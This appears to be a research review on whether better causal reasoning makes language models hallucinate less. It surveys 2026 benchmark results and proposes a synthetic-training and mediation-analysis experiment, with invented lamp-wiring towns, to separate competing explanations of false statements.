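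More knowledge does not reliably make a model decline more of the questions it can't answer. In its September review, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also attempted more of the questions it couldn't answer, and the two effects cancelled out in the net score. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 answered 7 percentage points more questions correctly than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

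The rate can also fall with little new knowledge. It dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The lowest rates on the current test are 4% for two versions of Gemini 4 and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't have learned more about the world than GPT-6 Astra, so it must avoid false answers mainly by declining to answer.

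### How well current models reason about causes

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the newest causal test, lets language models run experiments. In its repair tasks, the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse, has fallen. The system is governed by a structural causal model (SCM) that the language model can't see. The language model has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls to change. The researchers assign the controls' causal roles at random, so knowledge from training text is unreliable, and in some tasks the correlation in the ordinary records is misleading. To succeed, a language model has to achieve at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the cause.

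GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models stayed below 4%. The scores reflect more than causal understanding. By default, each turn shows only the latest result and the model's own notes. With the full history, Astra's success rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. A simple program that ranked controls by their correlation with output and then tested them found a working fix in 51% of tasks, about as often as Astra.

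Even when a model found a working fix, its explanation was correct only 55% of the time. In the other cases, the action worked but the model's claims about the cause were false, which is the reverse of the planning error on the payment page.

In another part of the test, where the question specifies the causal effect to measure or the decision to make, the models' ranking almost reverses. With the same supporting program, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%, GPT-6.1 Sol 47% and GPT-6 Astra 41%. Both GPT models reached 77% with a different program, so the program can matter as much as the model.

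Other tests from 2026 disagree about the previous generation too:

- Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked 220 open questions such as what would have happened without smartphones. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 56.3%. GPT-5.4 did the grading, and half the score depends on whether the answer's own text supports its causal steps, not on whether those steps are true.
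- In *CausalGame* (2026), which tests agents in games, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 58.4, about the same as the much older GPT-5-mini.
- *CCRV-Bench* (2026) uses images. When the test added constraints, GPT-5.5's score for predicting the result of an intervention fell from 94.2% to 76.6%, while its score for identifying causal relations stayed at 82.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 declined on both.

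### Do better causal reasoners state fewer false facts?

The available scores show no consistent pattern. GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall error rate in all three HalluWorld settings and the best what-if score, yet its hallucination rate on factual questions was about 86%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net factual score (33), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (26) and GPT-5.5 (20), the reverse of their order on the what-if questions. Three models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and *CausalGame* ranks two of them the other way round. GPT-6 Astra has the best repair score and a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rate is lower mainly because it declines to answer more often.

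Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because developers change many things between models. Larger models tend to store more facts and may also reason better about causes. Artificial Analysis attributes Fable 5's advantage over Opus 5 in factual knowledge to its larger size. Later training can change how often a model declines to answer without changing the information it has stored about the world. Some scores also reflect more than one model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 passed 9% of the factual questions to Claude Opus 4.8.

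A model with a search tool can look up a birthday and answer correctly without having stored the date or learned anything about causes. It still has to know what to search for, and background knowledge may help with that. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a model asked about an "MCP query" should recognise the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and not search for "Multi Client Persistence". This depends on knowing what the abbreviation means in that context, which is not causal knowledge either.

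## An experiment that could separate the accounts

Comparisons of finished models cannot isolate the effect of causal knowledge, but researchers could do so by writing the training text themselves and varying only what it reveals about causes. What follows is a proposal for such an experiment, which nobody has yet run. It should separate four accounts of why models make false statements:

- Causal structure: the model has not learned the mechanism that determines the answer.
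- Surface correlation: the model follows the strongest pattern in its training text, even where the pattern misleads.
- Data coverage: the training text contains too few similar cases.
- Self-knowledge: the model fails to notice that it doesn't know the answer.

### The nearest existing experiment

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained six small transformers on artificial structural causal models (SCMs) in which raising X raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes the two correlate negatively. Each prompt gave four observational records from one SCM and asked what Y would be if X were set to a certain value. The share of interventional training samples varied across the six transformers from none to 100%. They got the direction of the effect right in 5, 3, 2, 4, 4 and 4 of ten SCMs, so more interventional data did not help. All six reached similar losses.

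The records in the prompt mattered much more. A model that saw only observational records was right in 7 of 50 worlds. One that saw only records of X being set was right in 41, and one trained and tested with a mixture of the two was right in 18. When Xun removed the observational records from the mixed prompts, that last model gave the right direction in 7 of 9 worlds. It had learned to use interventions but followed the correlation when the prompt contained both kinds of record.

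Two of Xun's checks matter for any new design. The first showed that even a perfect reader of four noisy records would get the direction wrong 26% of the time, or 9% after averaging over eight sets of records. The second showed that the models learned to answer "up" because X raised Y in every training world. On CLadder problems with a negative effect, 96.3% of their predictions were still positive.

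Xun's models could not abstain and had no arbitrary facts to learn. The experiment therefore tests the learning link but not the error link.

### Towns with known wiring

The proposed world consists of several thousand invented towns. Each has six pairs of devices, such as a bridge lamp and a tower lamp. The bridge lamp is lit on half of all evenings, and each pair has one of two wirings:

- Forward: the tower lamp copies the bridge lamp. On one evening in ten it does the opposite all evening.
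- Hidden: a concealed clock controls both lamps. On one evening in ten the tower lamp does the opposite of what the clock dictates.

As with the two lights, both wirings produce the same ordinary logs, in which the lamps match on 90% of evenings. Half the pairs have one wiring and half have the other, so giving the same answer for every pair can't be right more than half the time.

Suppose both lamps are lit and a resident switches off the bridge lamp. The tower lamp goes out under the forward wiring but stays lit under the hidden wiring. The result of switching off the bridge lamp is a structure-determined fact because it depends on the wiring.

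Each town also has residents with randomly chosen birthdays, as in the invented biographies of the surname experiment. Some residents appear in many documents, some in one and some in none. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) counts any specific answer about an invented subject as a hallucination. A complete register of residents would justify that rule here, since any birthday given for someone outside the register would be false. The test should include both unfamiliar and nonexistent residents, because *HalluHard* found that models struggled with obscure real items rather than fabricated ones.

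A program can generate all this text. *CasualSynth* (2026) describes one that first computes the variables of an SCM and then turns them into documents. The program stores the noise behind each case, so it can change one variable, keep the noise the same and compute the exact counterfactual. A program could then check every claim, as in the controlled worlds of Liu and colleagues.

### Three training texts

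Researchers would train identical models from scratch on three versions of the text:

- Logs only: ordinary evening logs and notes about residents.
- True reports: the same, but with some log entries replaced by reports such as "we forced the bridge lamp on before dusk, and the tower lamp was dark".
- Scrambled reports: the same reports, each assigned to a randomly chosen town.

Scrambling keeps the causal wording and overall frequencies but removes the information about each town's wiring. This gives the experiment a control with wrong causal content, which Li, Shen and colleagues did not have when they trained models on causal graphs.

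*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) proves that a hidden common cause leaves even the best observational predictor with an error when someone intervenes. If someone forces the bridge lamp on in a hidden pair, that predictor has a mean squared error of 0.41 for the tower lamp, compared with 0.25 for a predictor given the wiring.

Twenty reports per pair would be enough to identify the wiring. The lamps should agree in about 18 reports under the forward wiring and 10 under the hidden one. A reader who answers "forward" whenever at least 15 agree would be wrong about 1% of the time for forward pairs and 2% for hidden pairs, and no model can be expected to do much better.

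All three texts would have the same number of tokens and mention every device and resident equally often, as in the size-matched control of Lade and colleagues. Within each text, half the towns would have five times as many ordinary documents as the rest, to test the coverage account separately. Researchers would train each version from several random starts and compare the models at equal loss on the same unseen logs. They should also publish results from throughout training, because one of Xun's models gained an advantage from interventional data but lost it as training continued.

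Every model also needs to learn what "forced" means and how to answer questions or say "I don't know", so all three texts would include the same practice towns, with true reports and worked answers to questions, including counterfactual ones. The tests would use only the other towns.

### Separate measurements

To measure how well a model has learned causal structure, researchers would ask it short questions about interventions and counterfactuals that never appeared in training. They would also train probes on the practice towns to decode each pair's causal structure from the model's activations, then apply those probes to the test towns.

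Researchers would count false statements in a different task. The model would write a bulletin about an unusual evening, such as one when a resident switches off a lamp halfway through. The training reports describe only lamps that someone set before dusk, so the model would have to work out how the wiring behaves in a new situation. A program would check each claim about the devices. Separate questions would cover birthdays.

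To test self-delusion, researchers would ask the model whether the bridge lamp was lit on an evening it has no information about, and require an answer. Then they would ask about the tower lamp, but allow "I don't know". In a control, they would put the same claim about the bridge lamp in the prompt but attribute it to a coin toss. If the model makes more false statements about the tower lamp after its own guess than after the coin toss, it is giving its guess undue weight. Having learned that the tower lamp copies the bridge lamp should not help here, because the wiring doesn't determine whether the bridge lamp was lit.

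The results must show the shares of correct, false and declined answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a 100-question test in which declining is always the correct response, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. In its other test, two GPT models that made no false statements under an instruction to abstain also declined 10% of the answerable questions. The proposed experiment would first ask every question with a prompt that states the penalty for a wrong answer, then repeat it with abstention forbidden. The second version would show whether the model can answer correctly, regardless of how readily it declines.

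### How mediation analysis works

If the model trained on true reports makes fewer false statements, the wiring it represents may not be the reason. Mediation analysis divides an effect according to the path it takes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their disease. To find the indirect effect, we withhold the drug but give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. Any change must then come from the aspirin. Doctors can rarely do this, because they would have to observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

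Researchers can run a neural network on the same input as often as they like. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, gave a language model the words "The nurse said that". It assigned 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it has for "man". Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the indirect effect as

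IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is the measured output, and z is the internal state, or mediator. Its normal value is z₁, and z₂ is the value the researchers insert.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, used this method to trace false answers to questions such as which country has Paris as its capital. They ran each question three times:

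1. They recorded the internal states and how strongly the model preferred the false answer, y = log(p(false answer) / p(true answer)).
2. They added random noise to the numbers representing the subject's name, and kept the noise that made the model favour the true answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run with one internal state restored from the original run, and measured the preference again.

If restoring a state brings back the false answer, that state contributes to the error. But the paper is unclear about the direction of the test. Its formula compares the third run with the first instead of the second, and the surrounding text describes inserting a state from the truthful run into the false one. This makes the size and sign of the effects hard to interpret.

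Yu and colleagues found two patterns of error. In some errors, the network's lower layers had retrieved little about the true answer, and the states that mattered most were in those layers. In others, the true answer had ranked among the top 1% of possible tokens at some layer, but attention in the upper layers failed to select it. The second pattern accounted for 78% of errors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The 1% threshold is generous, since the true answer could rank as low as 320th. The study gives a way to locate where in a network a false answer originates, but it doesn't test the error link because its questions did not depend on causes in the world.

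### Editing the wiring

Here the true reports correspond to the drug, the wiring that the model represents to the aspirin, and the false statements to the disease. Researchers would change the wiring that the logs-only model represents for each town to match what the true-reports model represents. They would locate this representation with the probes from the practice towns and edit it as Butkus and Kriegeskorte changed the weights of an SCM. If the represented structure is what reduces false statements, the logs-only model should then make about as few of them about the devices as the true-reports model does.

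An edit might only push the model towards the word "dark". Evenings when one lamp is lit and the other is dark can test for this. Suppose the bridge lamp is lit, the tower lamp is dark, and someone switches off the bridge lamp. Under the forward wiring, the tower lamp then comes on. Changing the represented wiring from hidden to forward should therefore change the model's answer from "lit" to "dark" when both lamps began lit, and from "dark" to "lit" when only the bridge lamp did. An edit that only favours one word cannot make both changes.

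Researchers should also make the reverse edit and see whether true statements become false. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) similarly tests both directions, by suppressing and amplifying neurons associated with false references. In a review of 116 works, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) recommends further controls, including paraphrases and random edits of equal size. In this experiment, random edits should change little, and editing the lamps should not affect birthdays.

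Three features of neural networks complicate the interpretation:

- The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that the usual definitions guarantee this only for linear models.
- Other parts of the network may compensate for a change, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls self-repair. A small effect therefore does not prove that the edited state is unimportant.
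- Errors may be easier to cause than to correct. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), one altered state was enough to start a false answer, but correcting it took changes over several steps. Researchers should therefore maintain each edit while the model writes the whole bulletin.

### What each account predicts

| Measurement | Causal structure | Surface correlation | Data coverage | Self-knowledge |
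|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about devices with true reports, compared with scrambled ones | Far fewer | About the same | About the same | About the same when the model must answer |
| Where those false statements concentrate | Pairs whose wiring the model represents wrongly | Hidden pairs, whichever text the model saw | Towns with few documents | Questions the model wrongly takes itself to know |
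| What reduces false birthdays | Nothing about the wiring | No prediction, since birthdays follow no pattern | More mentions of the resident | Better-placed abstentions |
| False claims that follow the model's own guess | No fewer with true reports | Match what usually follows such a claim in text | Most common in towns with few documents | Fewer if the model can tell a guess from a memory |
| Effect of overwriting the wiring | Statements change to fit the new wiring | No systematic change | No systematic change | Answers keep their content |

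The causal-structure account would lose support if true reports taught the model the wiring, as shown by its short answers, but its bulletins contained as many false statements as before. It would also lose support if the bulletins improved but overwriting the model's representation of the wiring had no effect on them, as long as the same edit worked in the practice towns. Without that check, the edit might have had no effect because the probe found the wrong part of the network.

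Correct statements about hidden pairs would be evidence against the surface correlation account, because the lamps still agree on 90% of evenings in the logs. The account would gain support if the true-reports model answered the short questions correctly but went back to following the correlation whenever a bulletin prompt included a few log entries, as Xun's models did.

The coverage account predicts that a model will make fewer false statements about devices in the towns with five times as many documents. The account would fail if the extra documents made no difference and true reports reduced false statements more than an equal number of scrambled ones. Hansen and Wang might reply that only true reports cover the effects of interference. That reply is weaker for bulletins, because no report describes someone switching off a lamp during the evening. If coverage includes any situation that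 a model can work out from the wiring, the two accounts make the same predictions.

If false statements fell even when abstention was forbidden, that would be evidence against self-knowledge as the explanation for the devices, though the account could still be right about birthdays.

### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Each model answers 1,000 questions about devices and 1,000 about birthdays, and may decline any of them:

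| Training text | Short intervention questions right | Devices: correct / false / declined | Birthdays: correct / false / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs only | 50% | 450 / 450 / 100 | 600 / 250 / 150 |
| True reports | 92% | 820 / 80 / 100 | 600 / 250 / 150 |
| Scrambled reports | 50% | 450 / 450 / 100 | 600 / 250 / 150 |

True reports reduce the number of false statements about devices by 370, from 450 to 80. Suppose that writing the correct wiring into the logs-only model lowers its count from 450 to 150. The indirect effect is then 300, or 81% of the total effect. Suppose also that writing the wrong wiring into the true-reports model raises its count from 80 to 670, while random edits change either model's count by fewer than ten. These results would strongly support the causal-structure account for devices, but they would not explain false statements about birthdays.

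The overall benefit depends on what people ask. If 5% of questions were about devices and 95% about birthdays, the share of false answers would fall only from 26.0% to about 24.2%.

Suppose instead that true and scrambled reports each led to 200 correct answers, 200 false ones and 600 refusals about the devices. The number of false statements would have fallen by more than half, but each model would still be wrong in half of the answers it gave. That result would favour the self-knowledge account, since the models would have become more cautious without learning the wiring.

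### Evidence that separates none of the accounts

Much of the evidence cited for or against causal understanding fits all four accounts. For example, *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that a language model can pick up fluent talk about causes from scientific writing. The model trained on scrambled reports would also write fluently about forcing lamps on, but it would be wrong about which lamps respond. Fluent writing about causes could therefore come from a causal parrot or from a model that has learned the mechanism.

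Accurate probes alone do not distinguish between the accounts either, since a model could represent the wiring perfectly and still rely on the correlation when it writes its bulletins. Mueller and colleagues note that probe studies have lacked consistent baselines and often included no causal test of their claims.

A higher benchmark score after causal training could come from the causal content, but the extra text might also have improved coverage or made the model decline to answer more often. Distinguishing these explanations requires training other models for just as long with scrambled causal content. Lade and colleagues also recommend deciding before the experiment what will count as an intervention.

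### From small models to large ones

The experiment would show whether causal structure can reduce false statements, and for which facts. It could not measure how many of the false statements that today's large models make come from missing structure, because nobody knows the complete causal graph behind their training text or how often people ask questions that depend on it.

The results might also change with model size. When Xun repeated the experiment with 0.93 billion parameters instead of 25.7 million, the model that saw mixed records still reversed the effect in 32% of the worlds it could answer, compared with 6% for the model that saw only interventions. But the worlds it got wrong were largely different. Across the two sizes, the models' estimated effects in each world had a rank correlation of only 0.08, whereas small models trained from different random starts agreed closely with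 each other.

Real text is also much messier than the towns, and developers train large models further after next-token prediction. Researchers could continue training an existing open model on the three texts to see whether the differences persist. Because the towns are invented, the model's earlier training could not have included their wiring, although what it learned about lamps and switches could still affect the results.
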